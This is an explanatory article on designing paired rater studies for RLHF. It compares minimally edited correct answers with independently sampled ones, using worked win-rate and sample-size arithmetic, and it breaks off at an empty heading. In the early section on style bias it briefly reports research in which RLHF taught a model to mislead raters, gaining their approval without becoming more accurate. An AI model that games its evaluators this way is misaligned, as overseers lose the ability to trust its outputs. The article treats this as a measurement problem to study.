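# Minimal edits and independent samples as correct alternatives in paired rater studies

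## Paired rater studies and two ways to make the correct answer

In a paired rater study, researchers show people two answers to the same question, one correct and one wrong, and record which they prefer or accept. Researchers run such studies on answers from language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models partly on people's judgements of their answers, so it matters what affects those judgements.

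In a paired rater study, raters see a wrong answer, usually taken straight from a model, alongside a correct one, called its *correct partner*. A researcher can make the correct partner by changing only the words in the wrong answer that must change for it to become correct, or by sampling separate answers from a model and keeping one that is right. The same raters can give quite different results on the two kinds of pair, and simple arithmetic shows why.

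### From people's choices to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to change a model based on people's judgements. Lambert's book-length introduction, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a *reward model*, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would probably prefer. Finally, they generate many new answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People compare answers only in the second step, and the reward model's scores replace their judgements in the third.

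Asking people for comparisons is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and marked the better one, which took three to five seconds per pair on average. The team asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found them easier to give in some domains, and they were equally useful for learning what people wanted. Feedback on less than 1% of an agent's interactions was enough to train it.

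To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used a rule that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, and it remains the most common one for language models. Give answer 1 the score r₁ and answer 2 the score r₂. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. During training, the penalty on each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as small as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes this as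 logistic regression (the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) on differences in reward.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether an answer is true. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the annotator happens to use on the answers that came up. Lambert makes a related point that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. This isn't a problem for requests with no correct answer, such as his example of a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, where people's preference is about the best measure available. But for a question like who is president of the United States, preference is only a proxy for correctness.

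Where software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can skip the stand-in and reward correct answers directly, a method Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. People's judgements therefore matter most on questions that no program can check. But researchers who want to measure how accurate raters are must know the right answers in advance, so they test people on checkable questions and hope the results also apply to the others.

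### Correctness and its appearance

Raters work quickly, often outside their own field, and they notice more about an answer than whether it is correct. *Style* here means everything else about the answer, such as its length, layout, tone and the evidence it offers. Lambert lists several ways style affects preference data. The opening of an answer can sway raters disproportionately, and raters favor flattery, agreement with the user's beliefs, and longer or more elaborately formatted answers.

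Collecting more labels can average out individual raters' slips, but not a leaning that most raters share. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the standard method treats disagreement between raters as noise around a fixed preference, so with enough labels the average approaches the true value. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted win rate of even a vastly better clip at 95%. But if most raters favour the tidier of two answers, adding more raters only gives a more precise measure of that leaning, and the reward model then passes it on to the language model. The worry is that the model will get better at seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, report a model that raters approved more often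 after RLHF although it was barely more accurate.

Asking raters for their reasons does not settle the matter either, because a rater won over by a confident tone will usually write, sincerely, that the answer is more accurate. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) collected written justifications along with people's choices and had a language model sort them by topic. About 61% of the justifications discussed correctness or completeness, and only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness. The team took the low figure for style as a sign that its instructions to focus on substance had worked, but it could also mean that raters did not notice how style influenced them. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs pairs in which one answer is known to be right.

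### Gold labels, win rates and false positives

A *gold label* is the verdict on correctness that a study treats as true. Gold labels come from tests, from a reference answer or from experts working without a time limit. Wen and colleagues used two of these sources. For questions about long passages, three to five people with no time limit had settled which option was right. For programming problems, a program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. The raters had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Gold labels are more reliable than the raters' verdicts because more time and resources go into them, but they can still be wrong, since a set of tests may miss a bug.

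Researchers use gold labels to calculate one of two figures, depending on what they show raters. In *side-by-side* rating, the rater sees both answers at once and chooses one. Researchers then report the *win rate*, the share of pairs in which raters choose the correct answer. Guessing gives 50%. In *single-answer* rating, the rater sees one answer and accepts it, rejects it, or gives it a mark. The usual figure is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. Wen and colleagues used single-answer rating, asking raters for their confidence that an answer was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100% and counting anything above 50% as acceptance.

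The false positive rate and the win rate cannot be converted into each other. A rater who accepts every answer has a false positive rate of 100%. If the same rater has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, the win rate may be 50% or much higher, because a person who would accept a wrong answer on its own can sometimes see the fault when a right answer is next to it. A rater who rejects every answer has a false positive rate of 0% without telling right answers from wrong ones, so the rate means little without the share of correct answers that the same rater accepts.

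Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities, then compare the two answers using six grades of preference, from "much better" one way to "much better" the other. Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could mark a pair as having no valid answer. Ratings and comparisons agreed closely overall, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference. However, 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still drew a consistent preference for one answer, and the team concluded that comparison picks up finer differences than rating does.

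Some of that 45.5% may come from the procedure. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three labels most alike. If five annotators chose at random between calling one answer "slightly better" and calling the other "slightly better", at least three would always agree. The general conclusion is still plausible, and single marks also have weaknesses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Some of those raters may have had no real opinion of the content.

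Side-by-side choices are not fully reliable either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between two unfamiliar texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. The result shows that people hold their stated preferences loosely, but it leaves open whether they chose carelessly in the first place. A rater who has worked out a sum also has more reason to notice a switch than someone reading two unfamiliar paragraphs.

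The wording of the question matters as much as the format. A rater can reasonably reward a pleasant tone when asked which answer is *better*, but not when asked which is *correct*. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave their annotators addressed this by ranking following the prompt's instructions first, correctness second, and formatting and clarity after that. If only one answer was correct, annotators were to mark it "much better". One example in the guidelines asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. Both answers are wrong, so the annotator should declare neither valid. Such a pair has no win rate, so paired rater studies keep only the pairs in which exactly one answer is right.

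### One question with two correct partners

We can compare the two methods on an item like the time zone one, but simpler. A train leaves at 14:40 and travels for 95 minutes. When does it arrive?

Arithmetic gives the gold label. One hour of travel takes the train to 15:40, another 20 minutes to 16:00, and the last 15 minutes to its arrival at 16:15. Suppose a model splits the journey sensibly but gets the last addition wrong. Its answer is below, with two correct answers that could be paired with it.

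| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The train leaves at 14:40. Adding one hour gives 15:40. Adding the other 35 minutes gives 16:05. The train arrives at 16:05. |
| Minimal-edit partner | The train leaves at 14:40. Adding one hour gives 15:40. Adding the other 35 minutes gives 16:15. The train arrives at 16:15. |
| Independent partner | **Arrival: 16:15.** 95 min = 1 h 35 min, and 14:40 + 1 h 35 min = 16:15. Have a good trip! |

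The wrong answer and its minimal-edit partner form a *minimal-edit pair*, meaning that they differ only in the words that must change for correctness to change. Here they differ in one digit, which occurs twice, and share the same plain tone and step-by-step working. Researchers can build such a pair by *repair*, which corrects a wrong answer that a model gave, as in the table, or by *error insertion*, which puts a mistake into a correct answer. Both methods resemble the contrast sets that researchers use to test language software, in which small changes to an item change its correct label.

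An *independent pair* is a wrong and a correct answer to the same question from separate attempts. If both attempts come from one model, it is a *same-model pair*. The independent correct answer in the table puts the final answer first and in bold, shortens the working, and ends cheerfully. The researcher chose none of these features. Another attempt by the same model might have been longer, or might have been just "Quarter past four, I think."

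In the minimal-edit pair, the answers differ only in the arrival time, so a hurried rater who spots the difference knows to check whether 16:05 or 16:15 is correct. In the independent pair, nearly everything else differs too, and the rater can form a preference without adding up the times. If the correct answer in that pair is the hesitant one-liner, only the wrong answer shows its working, which may favor it.

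### A simple model of the choice

The Bradley–Terry rule makes it possible to put numbers on this. Give each answer a score in two parts, one for correctness and one for style. A correct answer earns b points and a wrong one earns none. Style adds g times the answer's style rating, where g is the weight the rater puts on style. When the rater compares the two answers, only the difference between their scores matters, and that difference is b + g·d, where d is the style advantage of the correct answer over the wrong one. So the probability that the rater picks the correct answer is

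P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + g·d)))

Reward models use the same logistic curve. The split into correctness and style is a crude simplification made for this comparison, because it reduces length, layout, tone and evidence to a single number and treats all raters alike. The values used below, b = 0.8 and g = 1, are also invented.

| Pair | Style advantage d | b + g·d | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
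| Minimal-edit pair | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Independent pair, correct answer less appealing | −1 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Independent pair, correct answer more appealing | +1 | 1.8 | 86% |
| Even mix of the two independent pairs | −1 or +1 | | 65% |

In the minimal-edit pair, the two answers have the same style, so d is zero and raters choose the correct answer 69% of the time. A slight majority prefer the neatly worked wrong answer to the hesitant "quarter past four, I think", and adding raters would not reverse this. A large majority prefer the bold and cheerful version to the wrong answer.

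The last row shows that style can lower the win rate in an independent-pair study even when it favours neither side on average. Across the even mix, style helps the correct answer as often as it hurts it, yet the win rate is 65%, four points below the minimal-edit pair, because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%. Moving d from 0 to +1 gains 17 points, while moving it from 0 to −1 loses 24. An analyst who treated the 65% as a direct measure of correctness would estimate b at 0.64, when these raters have a b of 0.8.

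A researcher might want either of two numbers from these raters. The first is **the effect of correctness with style held fixed**, which is how much more raters favor an answer when it is correct and nothing else about it changes. This is b in the model, and the minimal-edit pair measures it directly. The second is **the rate at which correct answers win among the pairs raters actually see**, which depends on b, g, and which style differences occur and how often. Suppose the model under study gets better at presenting its mistakes, so that the wrong answer is the more appealing one in three pairs out of four. The win rate falls to 55%, even though the raters have not changed and the effect of correctness with style held fixed is still 0.8.

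The answers raters compare in practice depend on the setting. In RLHF they come mostly from the model in training or its close relatives because, as Lambert explains, preference data works best when it comes from the current family of models. A same-model pair comes closest to that situation, but it leaves out the many real comparisons in which both answers are right or both are wrong. Even a perfect estimate of the win rate therefore covers only some of the comparisons a reward model learns from.

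Mistaking either number for the other can lead to wrong conclusions. If raters cannot tell right from wrong (b = 0) but care about style (g = 1), and the correct answers in a study are always the more appealing ones (d = +1), they win 73% of the time. Raters with b = 1 and no interest in style would also produce 73%. Recording only who won each independent pair would not distinguish the two groups, but minimal-edit pairs would, giving 50% for the first and 73% for the second. Minimal-edit pairs, however, do not measure the weight of style, because g drops out of the formula when d = 0. Raters who ignore presentation and raters who care about little else can both pick the correct answer 69% of the time on these pairs, then behave very differently when the answers vary in presentation.

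All of this assumes that b is the same in both designs, which may not be true. When two texts are nearly identical, the difference between 16:05 and 16:15 is easy to see, and a rater who would never have checked the sum may now check it, which would make b larger for minimal-edit pairs. Or the rater may skim two answers that look alike, decide they are equivalent and click on either, which would make b smaller. The model does not predict which happens. Later evidence on how raters handle each kind of pair tests the assumption.

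## The case for minimally editing the wrong answer

Researchers who favour minimal edits argue that if two answers differ only in correctness, only correctness can explain why raters prefer one. Linguists have long used the same reasoning to show that English speakers treat *p* and *b* as different sounds. They need only "pat" and "bat", a minimal pair of words that differ in one sound and mean different things.

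*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to preference data. It splits the difference between preferred and rejected answers into three parts: the behaviour people want, such as accuracy; a shallow bias that happens to accompany preferred answers, such as frequent use of certain words; and ordinary variation in phrasing. A model can learn the bias instead of the wanted behaviour. Variation in phrasing doesn't mislead the model, but it obscures the wanted behaviour, so researchers need more data to find it.

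To remove both, the team asked people to correct mistakes instead of ranking whole answers. The answers were a model's descriptions of images, and annotators rewrote only the parts that didn't match the picture. The corrected answers averaged 64 words, with between two and three corrected segments each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Yu and colleagues add that annotators usually couldn't agree on a ranking when each answer had its own strengths and faults. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) similarly reports that workers agreed more often when they marked specific kinds of error than when they compared whole answers, which the researchers attribute to more concrete definitions. Those workers marked errors in single answers, so the result supports narrow questions in general, not minimal-edit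 pairs in particular.

In the choice model from the previous section, a minimal edit sets the style difference d to zero, which leaves b, the effect of correctness. Researchers developed the method on software before anyone applied it to raters, and their work shows what a careful edit involves.

### Contrast sets

Programs that classify text often pass tests by taking shortcuts. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where the second sentence follows from the first, so a program can use those words as a clue without comparing the sentences. It will still score well, because the test items come from the same source and contain the same clue.

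*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed editing each test item just enough to change its correct label while leaving any such clues in place. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one example, the original sentence says that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once" she was picked as an astronaut, and the program must identify which event came first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the answer.

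Formally, a contrast set is a sample of items within a small distance of the original. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for the distance between two sentences, so Gardner and colleagues relied on the judgement of experts, usually the people who had built the dataset. They advised against using crowd workers, who may not know what the dataset is meant to test. They also kept models out of the editing, because an editor who watches a model fail will start writing items for that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. Edits to grammatical analyses took about 15 minutes each.

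The team did this for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table gives the scores as percentages. Scoring methods differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
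| MATRES | Say which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Work out which word a phrase attaches to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Say whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Count or calculate from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
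| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions from a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Judge how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

*Consistency*, a stricter measure than accuracy, is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. A model that ignores the word the editor changed gives both versions the same label, so it gets one of them right and scores 50% for accuracy but 0% for consistency.

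The human scores are more relevant here than the model scores, because these models predate chatbots. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, making sure that nobody answered items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. So the edits didn't make the items much harder for a careful expert on the first three datasets, and the fall on Quoref was less than half the model's. A hurried rater might find the edited items harder than these experts did.

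Gardner and colleagues also point out that a wrong answer on a contrast set shows that a model has not learned the task, but right answers don't show that it has, because the model may still fail on an edit that nobody wrote. Similarly, raters who catch every wrong digit in a study's edited answers may still miss a faulty assumption.

### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used minimal edits for training as well as testing. They hired crowd workers and asked them to revise texts so that a different label would apply, keep the texts coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. They called the revised texts counterfactual because each shows what the text would look like if its label were different.

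Workers turned favourable film reviews into unfavourable ones and the reverse, taking about five minutes per review. Two workers revised each review, and the researchers inspected the results, rejected about 2%, and kept one revision for each of 2,440 reviews. The other task used pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair, workers rewrote one sentence to fit each of the other two labels and left the other sentence unchanged. Other workers then checked the new labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

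The table shows the percentage of reviews that each of two programs classified correctly. One is a simple classifier that counts words, and the other is BERT, a leading language model of the time.

| Training reviews | Word counter, original reviews | Word counter, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
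| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

A word-counting classifier trained on the original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. It had learned that "horror" suggests a bad review and "romantic" a good one, which was true on average in the originals. Workers had no reason to change those words when they reversed a review's verdict, so in the combined data "horror" appeared equally often with both labels and no longer predicted the label. Doubling the number of original reviews didn't have this effect, as the last row shows.

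The sentence pairs gave an even clearer example. A program that was given only the second sentence of each pair labelled 69% of the original test items correctly, although you need both sentences to tell whether one follows from the other. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%, so the program must have learned patterns in how people wrote the sentences. After training on a mix of originals and revisions, it scored 44%.

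The study also found two reasons to be cautious about editing answers. Workers who revised the same review often changed different places, especially in long texts. The overlap (places that both workers changed, as a share of places that either did) was 42% for the shortest reviews, 16% for the longest and 26% overall. A long text has many possible minimal edits, and a study's result may depend on which one the editor happened to choose. BERT could also tell revised reviews from originals 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) later objected in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes.

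### From classifiers to raters

A rater in a paired study is in the same position as the word-counting program, but judges whether an answer is correct. The rater can use length, layout and confident tone the way the program used "horror". These features may accompany correct answers often enough that a rater can do well by relying on them, without checking anything.

A minimal edit keeps all of these features the same in both answers. In the train example, only the arrival time differs, so a rater's opinion of the plain tone or the step-by-step working applies equally to both answers and cancels out. The researcher doesn't need to know which features raters like, or how much. This is an advantage over collecting independent pairs and adjusting the results statistically, because a researcher can only adjust for features that have been measured.

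Minimal editing also makes a win rate of 50% easy to interpret, provided researchers randomise which answer appears on the left so that a habit of clicking on one side cancels out. On minimal-edit pairs, 50% then means that correctness made no overall difference to raters' choices. On independent pairs, it could mean the same thing, or it could mean that raters value correctness but the wrong answers usually look better. With the choice model's values (b = 0.8 and g = 1), the win rate falls to 50% when the wrong answer is more appealing in 88% of pairs.

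The overall win rate can hide differences between questions, because raters might spot the error in half the questions and share the misconception behind it in the other half. Researchers should look at the win rate for each question as well as the average. If the correct answer wins well under half the time on a question, the error itself appeals to raters.

The claim that only correctness differs between the two answers is not strictly true, because the words that decide correctness can have an appeal of their own. For example, a popular myth may sound more familiar than the truth that replaces it. Supporters of minimal edits can reply that a rater study ought to detect plausible errors, so their plausibility belongs in the measurement. This reply is fair when the appeal comes from what the words claim. It is weaker when the correction introduces a technical term or a more precise-looking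 number, since raters may like those in any answer.

Contrast sets also suggest a measure for single-answer rating. If raters judge both answers in a minimal-edit pair, researchers can count how often a rater accepts the correct one and rejects the wrong one. Raters who accept or reject everything would score zero. A rater who sees the second version soon after the first will notice the change, so researchers can put many other items between the two versions, or give each version to different raters and compare acceptance rates between the groups.

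Minimal-edit pairs can't show how much raters care about style, which is why RM-Bench, a test for reward models, varies style deliberately.

### How many pairs a study needs

Removing differences in style also makes the effect of correctness easier to detect. In the choice model, the correct answer wins 69.0% of minimal-edit pairs and 65.4% of the even mix of independent pairs, so a researcher needs fewer minimal-edit pairs to distinguish the effect from chance.

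Suppose each pair gets one judgement and the judgements are independent. If raters were choosing at random, the win rate over n pairs would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/n). By the usual convention, researchers call a result significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark (80% power), the true win rate p must lie another 0.84 standard deviations further out. That gives

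p − 0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.25/n)

and, solving for n,

n = 2.8² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)² = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 in the last expression is 7.84 × 0.25, and it matches the significance threshold only by coincidence.

| Pairs | Win rate p | (p − 0.5)² | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-edit | 69.0% | 0.0361 | 55 |
| Independent, even mix | 65.4% | 0.0237 | 83 |

The minimal-edit study needs a third fewer pairs. The saving grows quickly as style differences get larger. If the style differences were twice as large (d = −2 or +2), the win rate on independent pairs would be 58.7% and the independent-sample study would need about 260 pairs. If raters ignored style, both designs would need 55 pairs.

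These figures assume that b is 0.8 in both designs. The advantage disappears if b falls below 0.64 for minimal-edit pairs, which could happen if raters skim two answers that look alike. Extra raters don't make up for a shortage of pairs, because people judging the same pair tend to make the same mistake.

Editing also does not always save more rating time than it takes. Kaushik and colleagues reported five minutes per revision, so editing 55 answers would take about four and a half hours. With one judgement per pair, rating 28 fewer pairs saves under an hour and a half at three minutes per judgement, and a little over four and a half hours at ten minutes. For short questions, then, the better reason to edit is that the result is easier to interpret.

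### Measuring how minimal an edit is

Everything so far depends on the edit being small, which researchers can check with *token edit distance*. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The distance is the smallest number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. Counting whole words for simplicity, the wrong train answer has 22 words and its minimal-edit partner differs in two. The bold and cheerful independent partner also has 22 words, but its distance from the wrong answer is 22, as large as if the two answers shared no words.

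The figure is worth reporting because asking for a minimal edit doesn't guarantee one. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, minimally revise answers from a small one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also sampled two answers to each question from the small model and had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better. The revised pairs shared 43% of their tokens on average, and the same-model pairs shared 39%. The distance in characters was 1,108 for the revised pairs, only 12% less than the 1,258 for the same-model pairs. One reason is that the instructions asked the stronger model to improve clarity and engagement as well as correctness. In the paper's example, the revision corrects a count of Paris restaurants from two to three but also adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A rater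 who preferred that revision might have been responding to either change.

The revised pairs still gave better results than the other datasets for training the small model, but this doesn't show how raters judge such pairs. Researchers who build training data also disagree about how the two answers should differ. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a split between those who want the largest possible gap in quality and those who want the smallest possible difference between the answers.

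Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine the two aims in one number, the distance-calibrated reward margin. It divides the desired difference between two answers by their total difference:

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the reward margin, the preferred answer's score from a reward model minus the other answer's, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The numerator is therefore the predicted win rate minus 50%. In the denominator, e is the token edit distance between the two answers, and p is the gap between the log-probabilities that the model being trained gives them. The 1 prevents division by zero.

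We can try this on the train example, using the choice model's invented scores for r and leaving out p. Huang and Goyal found that their method worked nearly as well without p.

| Correct partner | Edit distance (words) | Predicted win rate minus 50% | DCRM without p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | 2 | 0.19 | 0.063 |
| Independent, bold and cheerful | 22 | 0.36 | 0.016 |
| Independent, "Quarter past four, I think." | 22 | −0.05 | −0.002 |

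The minimal edit scores highest because the answers differ only slightly and nearly all of that difference is desired. In the middle row, however, the bold and cheerful answer has the largest margin only because the scores reward its style, which DCRM counts as desired. A reward model trained on people's preferences may favor style as people do, so using one to choose pairs for a rater study could introduce the bias the study was meant to exclude.

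Huang and Goyal found that training datasets with a higher average DCRM tended to produce better models, with a correlation of 0.59 between DCRM and improvement on a test scored by an automated judge. When they chose pairs only for small distance, the trained model beat a reference model 14.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% when they used the full measure and 12.6% before training. Choosing only for closeness had removed useful differences along with useless ones. A rater study avoids this problem because its gold labels guarantee that one answer is right and the other wrong.

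For the same reason, a rater study has little need for the numerator. It can report the edit distance directly, in tokens and as a share of the answer's length, next to the distance between same-model pairs on the same questions, so readers can see how much closer the editing brought the two answers. Edit distance can miss changes in tone, since replacing "probably" with "certainly" changes only one word but alters the whole tone. A second person should therefore read each pair and note any change that wasn't needed for correctness.

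### Repair and error insertion

A researcher can make a minimal-edit pair by repairing a wrong answer or by inserting an error into a correct one. Yu and colleagues repaired their image descriptions, while OpenAI had people insert bugs into code. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses a synthetic dataset with four types of corruption, which swap one entity for another, reverse an operator, reverse cause and effect, or leave out something crucial.

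Both methods hold style fixed, so a 50% win rate means the same thing for each, and the sample size is calculated the same way. Omissions are an exception because they shorten the answer, and raters may prefer the longer version for its length.

Repair tests raters on more realistic errors than error insertion does. The wrong answer comes from a model, so the share of raters who accept it is a false positive rate for that model's own mistakes. If the model has learned to present its mistakes persuasively, the repaired answer keeps that presentation, and raters must choose between two equally persuasive texts. With error insertion, the false positive rate describes mistakes that an editor thought of, written in the style of the model's correct answers, which may differ from the way it writes when it is wrong. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing to avoid tying their tests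 to one model's weaknesses, but a study of how people judge a particular model is meant to examine those weaknesses.

Inserting errors into correct answers gives the researcher more control than repairing wrong ones. The researcher can insert the same number of each type of error, or place an error early in some answers and late in others, and compare how often raters catch them. Repair is limited to the mistakes the model made, and some of those can't be fixed with a minimal edit. If the model used the wrong method from the start, correcting it means rewriting most of the answer. A researcher who drops those answers is left mainly with slips, which may be easier or harder to spot than the errors in the dropped answers.

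An editor who repairs one mistake may miss another, so the corrected answer needs a new gold label before it can count as correct. When an editor inserts an error instead, it must make the answer wrong and carry through to everything that depends on it. If an editor changed the train's arrival time to 16:05 in the last sentence but left 16:15 in the working, the answer would contradict itself, and raters could reject it without doing the sum.

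## The case for sampling a separate correct answer

Researchers who prefer independent pairs argue that these pairs resemble the comparisons used to train reward models, which are mostly between answers that models wrote separately. A study of how often people's choices in those comparisons favour the correct answer should therefore show raters the same kind of pair. Minimal-edit pairs give a cleaner measurement, but raters seldom compare such pairs outside a study.

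Researchers who sample realistic pairs can count how often the correct answer wins. A supporter of minimal edits could reply that researchers can predict this win rate by measuring the effect of correctness on edited pairs, measuring the effect of style separately, and combining the two in the choice model. That prediction would depend on the model's simplifying assumptions, which the direct count doesn't need.

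Sampling also removes the editor, whose choice of which words to change can affect the result. When several sampled answers qualify, a researcher can pick one at random.

### Where the answers come from

Developers differ in how many models they draw answers from. *IndoPref* (2025), a collection of 4,099 human comparisons in Indonesian, uses answers from five models, including GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1. For Llama 2, Meta repeatedly asked raters to compare answers from the newest versions of the model it was training. Training changes a model's answers, and according to *Llama 2* (2023), a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on answers unlike those it has seen. Raters may have a similar weakness, since someone who has learned to recognise one model's mistakes may miss another's. If so, a rater study needs answers from the current model, and its results will apply less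 well as the model changes.

Using several models can also make the results harder to interpret. Raters in the study by Wang and colleagues preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The team could not tell whether raters favoured the answer they read last or stronger models had supplied more of the second answers. Randomising the order would have separated the two explanations.

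Some preference data doesn't come from side-by-side comparison. Lambert describes a shortcut in which developers score each answer on its own, then pair the highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Developers turned UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's scores for individual answers, into pairs this way. Findings from a study of how people choose between two answers would not apply to that data, even if the study used realistic pairs.

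### Rules for judging correctness

Realistic pairs are not enough if the raters follow different rules. The guidelines Wang and colleagues published are unusually exact about correctness. Annotators had to search the internet when they were unsure whether an answer was right, and to treat misleading or incomplete answers as less correct than complete ones. They had to prefer the answer that challenged a false premise if the question contained one, and the answer that expressed uncertainty if the question had no definite answer.

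A paired rater study usually treats correctness as yes or no, so it leaves out cases in which one answer is merely less misleading than the other. It may also forbid internet searches or give raters too little time for them, and so could underestimate annotators whose rules allow more checking.

The guidelines also let annotators mark an answer "slightly better" only if the two answers were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. Annotators had to choose "much better" when only one answer was correct, but also when the answers differed greatly in readability or formatting. Researchers therefore can't tell from a "much better" label whether the annotator found an error or disliked the layout. Those who copy this scale should separately ask annotators which answer is correct.

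### Ties

Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would have to commit to one answer, and required them to choose the shorter one when two answers seemed equal in every other respect. In the train example, an annotator who misses the wrong arrival time in the minimal-edit pair sees two answers of the same length and has to rely on personal judgement, but in an independent pair the same annotator picks the shorter answer, which may be the wrong one.

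Averaging the annotators' marks reintroduced ties. For example, if two annotators marked the first answer "slightly better" and a third marked the second "slightly better", the average rounded to zero. The team left the 22% of tasks that ended in ties out of the training data. It had already dropped another 10% because the marks were too far apart.

Dropping these tasks can make the final labels more accurate than the individual raters. Suppose three raters each choose the correct answer 65% of the time, independently of one another, and always mark their choice "slightly better". Averaging then keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. These are 32% of all pairs, and the correct answer wins 86% of them. Real raters tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A researcher who wants to predict the labels a reward model is trained on should apply the same averaging and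 report the win rate before and after it.

Other projects handle ties differently. Raters for Llama 2 had to choose an answer, but could call it "negligibly better/ unsure". Lambert notes that developers often keep only which answer won, even when raters give fine grades. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) says that human preference data rarely includes an option for indifference, because a tie seems to carry no useful information. One exception is *TaP* (2025), in which three PhD students could choose "Tie" and agreed with one another on nearly 80% of a sample of 300 pairs.

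Weak preferences may be unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" pairs. Ten people is a small sample, but the result suggests that when raters must choose between two similar answers, their choices are partly random.

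### Edited answers in real preference data

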